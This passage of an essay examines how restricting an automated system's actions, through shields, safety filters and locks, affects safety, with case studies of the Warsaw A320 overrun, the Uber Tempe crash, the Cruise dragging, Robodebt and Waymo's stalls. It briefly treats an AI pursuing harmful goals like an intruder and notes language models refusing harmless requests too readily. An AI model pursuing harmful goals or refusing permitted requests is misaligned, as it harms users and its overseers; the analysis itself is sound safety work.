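These results lead to a limit on how much information a regulator with a fixed action set needs. A policy for one step groups situations by the action it assigns to them, so c actions give at most c groups. A regulator that receives only the situation's group can do exactly as well as one that receives every detail, because both would take the same action. For a single task and a single step, the regulator therefore needs to distinguish at most c classes of situation, which takes at most log₂ c bits.

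The drill shop's program can settle all six complaints in its original table with refunds and repairs, so it needs to sort them into only two classes. In that table, it can do this by date of purchase alone, giving a refund in the first month and a repair after that. It needs no information about motors. The butler needs to know only whether his guest is Mrs. B. In both cases, the number of classes equals the size of the smallest set of actions that has coverage, and no regulator that succeeds every time can have fewer classes.

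A regulator with few actions can thus manage with a very coarse model, but it may still need to perceive fine differences. A mushroom picker has two actions, picking a mushroom or leaving it, and needs only two classes, edible and poisonous. But some deadly species look much like edible ones, and having only two actions doesn't help a picker who can't tell them apart.

There is no limit to how much a regulator may need to perceive to make even a simple decision. Suppose a machine has twenty switches, each as likely to be on as off, and is safe to start only when an even number are on. The switches have 1,048,576 combinations, and the operator has to read all twenty correctly to learn one bit, whether the number is odd or even. After reading only nineteen, the operator can do no better than chance. Similarly, an AI system that can only approve or block a payment may need to understand the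 payment in detail. Misperception has contributed to accidents with automated systems that had very few responses.

The limit of c classes also assumes one task and one step. A regulator that learns its task only after making its observations has to remember any difference that could matter to some task. With c actions and t possible tasks, there are up to cᵗ patterns of response, so two actions and ten tasks can require as many as 1,024 classes. The weather adviser may need all 1,024 if her ten callers ask about unrelated things, but she needs only eleven if they all ask about rain and differ only in their thresholds, because ten thresholds divide the chance of rain into eleven ranges.

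The theorem by Richens and colleagues requires only that an agent have at least two actions. Even an agent with just two must therefore contain an accurate world model if it can handle a wide range of long goals, but an agent whose only task takes one step doesn't need such a model, even if it has a thousand actions to choose from. So an overseer can infer little about how much a general-purpose AI agent knows from the fact that it has few tools. Limiting the agent's tasks and the number of steps it may take reduces what it needs to know more than limiting its tools does, though it might have learned more than it needs.

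Even when a narrow system can work with a coarse model, somebody usually needs a finer one to find the right classes. The drill program can sort complaints by date of purchase because its designer knew the shop's rules and when different faults tend to appear. If the shop stops doing repairs, or extends refunds to three months, the program can't work out new classes from the ones it has stored. A regulator that kept more of the facts might be able to. Otherwise, the program will keep using the old classes until the designer notices the change and redraws them.

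## Can removing actions make a system less safe?

A system with fewer actions can work with a coarser model, but it may lose the one action that would have prevented an accident. Suppose a car is heading for a cliff at 20 metres per second, with no room to turn. Hard braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, and gentle braking by 2. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needs 25 metres to stop with hard braking and 100 metres with gentle braking. Now suppose an engineer removes hard braking, perhaps because a faulty computer once slammed on the brakes in traffic. A car 60 metres from the cliff is still on the road, but it can no longer stop in time.

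### Where safety is still possible

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that a controller must do more than avoid failure at each step, because it can enter a state that is not yet a failure but from which failure is unavoidable. The states from which some policy can keep the system acceptable indefinitely form the viability kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls all other states "unviable". With hard braking, a car at speed v is in the kernel if it is more than v²/16 metres from the cliff. With only gentle braking, it has to be more than v²/4 metres away.

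One can find the kernel by working backwards, as *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. The method starts with a list of all currently acceptable states and deletes every state from which no action is certain to lead to a state on the list. It repeats this step because each round of deletions may leave other states without such an action. After k rounds, the list contains the states from which the system can stay acceptable for k more steps. The kernel is the set of states that are never deleted.

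Removing actions can shrink the kernel or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it. Let A be the full action set and B the set that remains after some actions have gone. If a state is in the kernel for B, some policy that uses only actions in B keeps the system acceptable from there indefinitely. Those actions are all in A too, so the same policy is available with the full set, and the state is in the kernel for A. In symbols,

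kernel(B) ⊆ kernel(A).

Removing actions leaves the kernel unchanged if safety never depended on them. For example, taking away the car's horn does not change how far from the cliff the car has to start braking.

The proof assumes that removing an action leaves the rest of the world unchanged, but it can also change the disturbances the system faces. For example, a shop assistant who cannot open the safe may be safer than one who can, because robbers who know about the time lock don't bother to threaten anyone. The kernel also shows only where staying safe is possible, and a system inside it may still fail to take the actions needed. A car with excellent brakes may be well inside the kernel and still go over a cliff because the driver is asleep.

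### The same action in good and bad hands

Suppose an intruder takes over a system and wants to do as much harm as possible. Whatever the intruder can do with the smaller set of actions was also possible with the larger one. Removing actions can therefore only reduce the worst harm the intruder can do, or leave it unchanged. If H is the harm that a policy causes,

lowest H with B ≥ lowest H with A, and highest H with B ≤ highest H with A.

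For example, a program might control the doors of an office building at night. The table gives invented harm scores from 0 to 100.

| Situation | Unlock all doors | Leave doors locked | Call a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1 | 50 | 20 |
| Ordinary night | 40 | 0 | 1 |

A program that always makes the best choice unlocks the doors in a fire and otherwise leaves them locked. If the owner removes the command to unlock, the best remaining choice in a fire is to call a guard, and the harm rises from 1 to 20. An intruder would unlock the doors on an ordinary night, causing a harm of 40. Without that command, the worst the intruder can do that night is call a guard for no reason, causing a harm of 1.

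If there is a fire one night in a thousand, removing the command raises the perfect program's average harm from 0.001 to 0.02 per night and lowers the intruder's from about 40 to about 1. An AI system that pursued harmful goals would be like the intruder. Most systems are somewhere in between, because they have no harmful intentions, or no intentions at all, but sometimes choose badly.

### When the chooser makes mistakes

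The economist Ronald Heiner worked out in 1983 when a fallible agent should keep an action. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, explains the rule and connects it with Ashby's law. Let p be the probability that it is the right time for the action. The agent takes the action with probability r when the time is right and with probability w when it is wrong. Let g be the gain from using it at the right time and ℓ the loss from using it at the wrong time. On average the action brings a gain of p·r·g and a loss of (1 − p)·w·ℓ, so it is worth keeping if

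r/w > ((1 − p)/p) × (ℓ/g).

Suppose the door program recognises 95% of fires and calls a guard in the others. Being able to unlock the doors in a fire prevents 20 − 1 = 19 units of harm, and unlocking them on an ordinary night causes 40. With one fire per thousand nights, the right-hand side is 999 × 40/19, or about 2,100. The owner should keep the command only if the program wrongly unlocks the doors less than once in about 2,200 ordinary nights. If the building contains little worth stealing and wrongly unlocking the doors causes only 4 units of harm, the limit is about once in 220 ordinary nights.

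Heiner also argued that agents read their surroundings less reliably as those surroundings become more volatile, so fewer actions pass the test. This is consistent with the popular form of Ashby's law, under which a regulator needs more actions for complete control of a more varied environment. Heiner's condition is a guide for regulators that cannot achieve complete control. In a later paper, Langlois and Thomas Miceli showed that his conclusion depends on the assumption that volatility makes agents worse at recognising situations. Without that assumption, volatility is no reason to give up actions.

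Langlois adds an action that suits every situation moderately well. In his example, an agent must match one of three moves, earning 3 points for a match and nothing for a mistake. A fourth, "generic" action always earns 2 points. An agent does better by trying to match if it succeeds more than two thirds of the time, and by always taking the generic action if it succeeds less often than that. The agent can't misuse the generic action, because taking it requires no information.

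### When stopping or declining is safe

If a system has a safe default action, one that is acceptable in every situation it can encounter, it can stay safe by always taking that action. The kernel then contains every state the system can encounter, whatever other actions the designer removes. Removing them makes the system less useful but no less safe, and still limits what an intruder could do. A designer who has a safe default can therefore resolve the conflict in the door table by choosing the shorter list.

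A text assistant often has such an action because it can decline a request. Declining usually leaves the user no worse off than before they asked. An assistant that declines everything is safe in this sense, but nobody would use it.

A car in fast traffic has no single action that is sure to make it safe. Stopping in the lane may cause a crash, and so may continuing at the same speed. In some accidents with automated vehicles, the fallback manoeuvre itself did harm. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Both have safe states, such as the car standing at the roadside or the aircraft on the ground, but each needs a series of well-chosen actions to get there. A designer who relies on the ground as an aircraft's safe state must leave it every action it needs to land. Software can have the same problem halfway through a job. If an agent moving a customer database has deleted the old copy before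 writing the new one, stopping at that moment loses the data.

Declining isn't always safe for a text assistant either. If someone asks how to stop heavy bleeding, a refusal delays help that the injured person may need immediately. The drill shop's customer with the smoking battery also needs a quick answer. Whether refusal is a safe default therefore depends on what people ask, and language models that refuse too readily also turn away harmless requests. A designer can make refusal safe again by keeping urgent requests away from the system, but only if the people who make them have a better source of help.

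### Blocking an action only when necessary

The owner of the office building would do better to forbid unlocking at night unless there is a fire. Engineers study restrictions of this kind in supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham founded and later surveyed in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. The theory covers systems that change through abrupt events, such as a machine starting or breaking down. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) divides these events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot.

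Suppose one machine in a factory puts finished parts on a shelf that holds a single part, and another machine takes them off. The supervisor can prevent the first machine from starting but can't stop it from finishing. It therefore has to forbid a start only while there is a part on the shelf, because the next part might arrive before the second machine has made room. A supervisor that also forbade a start whenever the second machine was busy would be just as safe, but it would delay production unnecessarily. The aim is a "maximally permissive" supervisor, which forbids as little as safety requires.

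A supervisor of this kind can only forbid events. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) extends the theory so that the supervisor can also force certain events to happen before an uncontrollable event does. The system under control still makes the final choice among the events that remain, as in the original theory. Reniers and Cai proved that a maximally permissive supervisor still exists in this setting and gave an algorithm for finding it. Forcing matters wherever doing nothing is dangerous, because prohibitions alone cannot make a system act in time.

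In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They compute a "shield" in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, since three seconds could add 6 litres. If the level gets too low, the shield opens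 the valve and keeps it open until there are at least 4 litres, enough to last through three seconds with the valve closed. Between these levels, the learner can look for the settings that use the least energy.

Permanently banning either action would be much worse than using the shield. Without "open", the tank can run dry, and without "close", it can overflow, so either ban leaves no level from which safety is certain. The shield forbids each action at times but keeps the kernel intact, because it blocks only actions that might lead outside the kernel. From any state in the kernel, at least one action is certain to keep the system inside it, so a safe action always remains.

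The door program could have a shield too. If harms of up to 5 are acceptable, the shield would allow only one action in a fire, unlocking the doors, and two on other nights, leaving them locked or calling a guard. The best program could then do as well as with the full list, and an intruder could do no more than 1 unit of harm in either situation. But the shield has to know whether there is a fire, so an intruder who could fake the alarm could still open the doors.

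A restriction can depend on the situation without being a safety shield. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) tested a simulated car that could change its steering only slightly at each step. In one version, training began to converge about twice as fast as with the full set of actions, and the success rate was similar. But a limit chosen for smooth driving also rules out a sudden swerve. The paper also describes an earlier design that blocks lane changes that might lead to a collision, and switches to adaptive cruise control if no safe action remains.

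### What shields cost in practice

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce long-run performance relative to the best policy that never fails. A learner trained behind a perfect filter, which steps in only when an action would leave the kernel, approaches that policy's performance as its training improves. The comparison excludes policies that earn more reward by occasionally failing, so the theorem does not show that avoiding failure has no effect on the best achievable performance.

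They also tested two filters on a simulated car. The more reliable one simulates each proposed action followed by a series of fallback actions, and allows the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state. Over five training runs on each of two tasks, the car never hit a wall or obstacle, and it performed at least as well as cars trained without a filter. This filter works because the simulated car is safe once it has stopped. Stopping on a motorway is dangerous, so the filter's designers would have to find another safe state there.

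A filter that looks only one step ahead can let a system drive into a trap. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead estimates whether a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next crossing, will end safely, and makes risky manoeuvres less likely. Ascari and colleagues tested it in a simulated town where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On the larger of two maps, the method cut safety violations during training by 87% compared with an unshielded learner that used the same manoeuvres, and by 83% compared with one that learned under a safety constraint. With safety estimates learned beforehand, violations fell almost to zero. The program still quickly learned the best route, but it had correct safety rules and perfect sensors, which few real systems have.

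Robots with imperfect filters show a less favourable trade-off:

| Robot | Harm | Harm without and with filter | Success without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand moving objects | Drops in 1,200 attempts | 16 → 4 | 95.2% → 91.5% |
| Team carrying a load | Collision steps per thousand | 127.5 → 1.9 | 67.3% → 59.3% |
| Arm near moving hazards | Attempts with a collision | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

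The figures for the hand come from Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), who tested their filter on a real robot in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*. The filter makes small corrections to the hand's movements instead of blocking them. It has no information about the hand's task, which helps to explain why the hand succeeded less often. In a simulated test with a rubber duck, the filter also did better than one that takes over only when it predicts a drop. Chuang and colleagues suggest this is because an object can slip from a seemingly firm grip after a barely visible movement, so a filter that has to predict the drop often reacts too late.

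The team of robots comes from *SAGE* (2026), where the filter almost eliminated collisions but increased another harm, because the robots dropped their load more often. A training method designed to work with the filter raised success to 71.0%, above the unfiltered rate, with only 0.5 collision steps per thousand. Much of the original loss of performance therefore came from how the robots had learned to work with the filter rather than from the restriction itself. The figures for the arm come from *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026). The small drop in success was not statistically significant, but the filtered arm still collided in more than a quarter of its attempts.

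Even a carefully computed shield depends on its model of the world. Alshiekh and colleagues guarantee safety only as long as the surroundings behave as their simplified model allows. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies systems whose exact risks are unknown in advance. Suppose an action has between a 10% and a 30% chance of leading to disaster, and the designer will accept at most 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it. Blocking it can be self-defeating, because a learner that is never allowed to try an action cannot find out how risky it is.

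A shield that tolerates some risk can also let the system reach a state in which every action is too dangerous. Blocking them all would leave the system with nothing to do, but a moving car keeps moving even if its controller does nothing. In that case, the shield that Brorholt and colleagues use allows only the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

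## How has automation with too few responses failed?

A rule that blocks dangerous actions can also block a necessary one if the system misidentifies the situation. This has happened on runways and roads. When automation fails in unusual conditions, people often say it had too few responses, which can refer to any of three faults. The system may have lacked an action that would have helped, had the action but failed to distinguish the situation from one that called for something else, or been blocked by a rule from using it. One can tell these faults apart by imagining one change at a time and asking whether the accident would still have happened.

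### A landing in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one passenger died. The aircraft had three ways to slow down on the ground: wheel brakes, thrust reversers that redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and spoilers, which are panels on the wings that rise to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway.

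Spoilers or reversers that opened fully just before landing could make an aircraft drop out of the air, so the A320's automatic systems kept them locked until sensors indicated that the plane was on the ground. The reversers required a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each of the two main landing gears. The spoilers required either the same load or wheels turning faster than 72 knots on both sides. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, also based on wheel speed. The pilots could not override the locks on the spoilers and reversers.

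The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind, so they approached about 20 knots faster than usual and banked to the right against a crosswind. By touchdown the wind was partly behind them, with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels touched down 9 seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those 9 seconds the pilots tried the wheel brakes and full reverse thrust, but neither worked. After the left wheels touched down, the reversers took another 5 seconds to reach full power. The tyres slid on the wet surface, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

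Between the left wheels' touchdown and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by an average of about 1.9 metres per second every second. A rough calculation suggests that if it had slowed at that rate from the first contact, it would have stopped a few dozen metres before the end. But it might not have braked so well at the higher speed, with the wings still carrying much of its weight, so it may or may not have stopped in time without the delay.

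The aircraft had the actions it needed, but its locks blocked them. A locked reverser is as useless to a pilot as a missing one, but the difference matters to a designer because the same rule could have locked any additional braking device too. The actions were blocked because the rule recognised only "landed" and "not landed", and wrongly classified a fast landing on one set of wheels as "not landed".

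Polish investigators nevertheless attributed the accident to the crew's decisions. They found that the locks had limited the crew's ability to brake, and that the operating manual had too little information about longer landing distances. They also concluded that the crew could still have abandoned the landing and climbed away, which no rule blocked.

### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the car by adding its own driving system to a Volvo. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

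| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Planned to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
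| 1.2 | 43.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her. Its sensors had detected her in good time, but the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, so it treated her as a new object each time and could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

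Even after the software recognised the emergency, its rules kept it from braking hard. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration of more than 5 m/s² per second. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software could brake up to its limits, but only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

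The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the wait began. If the software had started braking at once within its limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking would have built up so slowly. Uber later allowed the deceleration to change four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. The local police estimated that the car could decelerate on that road at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²), which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but slowly. By this calculation, the limits on how hard and how quickly the car could brake did more harm than the one-second wait.

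Volvo's simulations support the same conclusion. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency.

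Better recognition would have helped even more. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of its software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. The Tempe car's brakes were therefore strong enough, but its software first failed to recognize her as a pedestrian and then was not permitted to use the brakes fully. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

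Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, since an unnecessary emergency stop can also cause a crash. After the accident, Uber removed the one-second wait and reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before, so the change might still have caused more unnecessary hard braking at the original speed.

### A pull-over in San Francisco

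On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the published investigation reports to reconstruct what happened next.

The woman entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. Braking immediately would have avoided the collision, but the software did not send a braking command for another half second. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The software then detected that a wheel was slipping and brought the car to its final stop, 8.8 seconds after the impact. If it had not detected the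 slipping, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The taxi had the right action available. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, its software could respond to a collision by either pulling over or remaining stationary. The taxi was already stationary, and staying that way was the better choice.

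The software chose wrongly because it misclassified the collision as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that engineering consultants found two more errors. The software did not detect where the woman was, and it got the car's own position wrong. A camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

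Like the mushroom picker, the software had only two classes to tell apart: someone was under the car, or no one was. This was hard because the car's body blocked some of the sensors.

A lock would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, unlike the one in Warsaw, which held back a useful action. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. He also thinks the Cruise car should have waited briefly for advice from the company's remote staff, who connected to it when it was already pulling over. Both proposals restrict what the car may do, so the accident supports using well-chosen restrictions as much as it shows the danger of crude ones.

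The industry calls the state the taxi was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the standard behind the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. He suggests that criticism of Cruise's cars for stalling and blocking traffic may have encouraged the designers to make them clear the lane quickly. After most collisions, pulling over is sensible because a blocked lane is a nuisance. According to NHTSA, Cruise later told regulators that the fault could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

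Most of the published evidence comes from an investigation that Cruise and General Motors commissioned from a law firm. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, does not cover the safety of the cars, and the attached technical analysis is heavily redacted. Smith (2024) notes that the firm worked for both companies but wrote nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The details that reflect badly on the company, such as the restart after a twentieth of a second, are therefore easier to trust than those that excuse it.

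### One rule for uneven earnings

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, made a similar mistake with welfare payments. People's benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. If someone did not supply the fortnightly figures, the program could spread the total evenly over the year and demand repayment of any benefits that seemed overpaid based on that average.

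Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is 26,000 dollars, which averages 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The program would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight she was out of work, and would calculate that she owed money.

The average hides a great deal of variety. If a job pays either 2,000 dollars or nothing each fortnight, there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible patterns of earnings over 26 fortnights, but only 27 possible annual totals. The total alone doesn't show whether someone worked for the first half of the year or every other fortnight.

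Robodebt therefore lacked a distinction, because it had lost the information it needed before it calculated any debt. Officials could have restored that information by asking employers for payslips, but not by adding more types of letter or repayment plan. Permission was also missing, but in a different sense from the Warsaw accident, because the program acted without it. In a 2019 court case, the government conceded that averaging alone was not a sufficient basis for a debt, and a royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. The scheme failed less because of any limit of the technology than because officials chose the rule and kept using it.

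### Closed lanes on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, from the state's freeways. The department found that the taxis posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides throughout the United States, having already had to halt them in California once that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

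No public second-by-second account of these incidents exists, so any diagnosis is provisional. The cars can slow down, change lanes and stay behind another vehicle, and in most of the reported situations one of those actions would presumably have been enough. The most likely fault is again that the cars failed to distinguish one situation from another. A lane behind a row of cones may be physically clear but closed to traffic. A patrol car holding back traffic may look much like any other slow vehicle, but overtaking it defeats its purpose.

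The department's order kept the cars away from the places where they had made these mistakes, much as a fence keeps people away from an industrial robot. It did not give the cars a new action or improve their recognition. The order will prevent further incidents on freeways, but the cars could still make the same mistakes on city streets, which can also have cones and police officers.

### Failures and averages

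A lack of physical means to act was not the main problem in any of these cases. The A320 had reversers, the Tempe car had strong brakes, and the Cruise taxi could stand still. None of them is a clear example of the limit that Ashby proved. They fit better with his broader point that a restriction anywhere between the disturbance and the response can prevent full regulation. The selection of cases may exaggerate how rarely physical limits are the main problem, because people tend to plan around obvious ones, such as a train's inability to steer round a fallen tree. Designers are less likely to foresee that a machine will fail to distinguish between situations.

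These cases were all chosen because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often restrictions cause harm. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, according to the NTSB. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before the San Francisco accident, the first in which one of them injured a pedestrian. Accident reports also leave out the times a lock worked, for example by keeping a thrust reverser closed in flight.

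Waymo's driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles up to June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). The result depends on which drivers and roads count as comparable, but the difference is large. It suggests that a system can mishandle some unusual situations and still be much safer on average than the people it replaces.

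Waymo's cars have a large action set in ordinary driving, and the company mainly restricts where they may go. Their safety record therefore doesn't show that a short list of actions is safe. It is better evidence for limiting the situations a system meets than for limiting its actions, though it doesn't separate the benefit of choosing suitable roads from the benefit of driving well on them.

The comparison also leaves out failures that injure nobody. Waymo says its freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted even if they had happened before the end of June. Cars that merely stall and block a street, as some of Waymo's did during a power cut in San Francisco, would not count either.

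Even 270 million miles is a short distance for studying the rarest accidents. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* gives Cruise's estimate that, before the recall, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the lower rate, the expected number of such collisions in 270 million miles is 2.7, and there is about a 7% chance of seeing none. If a fault causes an accident only once in a billion miles, there is a 76% chance that it would not appear over that distance. A fleet can therefore have an excellent average record even if its cars have a response like Cruise's pull-over, which is suitable after almost every collision but disastrous in a rare case.

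## Can people handle the cases that a narrow system cannot?

Even a fleet of self-driving cars with an excellent average record meets situations that its designers did not plan for. The system then usually stops and refers the case to a person, which adds a column called "ask someone" to the outcome table. A person can do many things that the system can't, so this column looks like the best one, but the person is also a regulator with limited information and time. Even a helper who knows what to do can't help a second car while busy with the first.

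### The hardest cases and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the role of people who back up automatic systems, mainly in industrial plants. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection and often include dealing with abnormal conditions. More may depend on the operator as the control system becomes more advanced.

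Operators lose their manual control skills when they don't use them. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots in both directions. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic plant may perform like a novice on the day it fails, when something unusual is probably wrong and the job takes more skill than average. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which isn't possible for someone who has to take over within seconds.

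Watching for trouble is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Having them keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge recommended regular practice on the real controls or on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. But a company is likely to cut its support staff as its machines improve.

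Bainbridge's argument applies less directly to staff who answer requests from machines all day. They get plenty of practice, and she thought that frequent alarms kept operators skilled. But they practice on common requests, and practice does not give them more time when many requests arrive at once.

### How many helpers a fleet needs

Suppose a company runs a thousand driverless cars, and each needs one minute of help per hour. Together they need 1,000 minutes of help per hour, which would keep about 17 operators busy (1,000/60).

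If the cars get into difficulty independently, the number that need help at one moment varies around 17 with a standard deviation of about 4, and it exceeds 30 only about 0.1% of the time. A company could reasonably think that 30 operators on duty would be enough, even with bad luck.

An event that affects all the cars at once, such as a snowstorm, removes this protection. If it multiplies requests tenfold, the cars need 10,000 minutes of help per hour, which takes about 167 operators. Each car now drives for five minutes and then needs one minute of help. With only 30 operators, 30 cars can be helped each minute, so each of the thousand cars gets help once every 1,000/30, or about 33, minutes. It spends about 27 of those minutes waiting. At any moment, about 820 cars are stopped, waiting for an operator.

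Real companies publish too little data for anyone to repeat this calculation for their fleets. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, all refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. But Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If every vehicle were on the road, they could give each one at most 1.4 minutes of attention per hour.

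### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes first sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The assistant sends the car advice about the safest action but does not drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

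This worked at first. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights in the first hours after noon. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

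Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stop in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of these stops. Waymo warned that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes, so it overstates how many cars were stuck at dark lights. But two minutes is a long time to block an intersection, and the count does not show how much longer each stop lasted.

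According to San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing that the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

The cars could usually cross dark signals, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and had not yet adapted them to the larger fleet. Philip Koopman, who had also analysed the Cruise accident, was quoted in Fortune (2025) calling the episode an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

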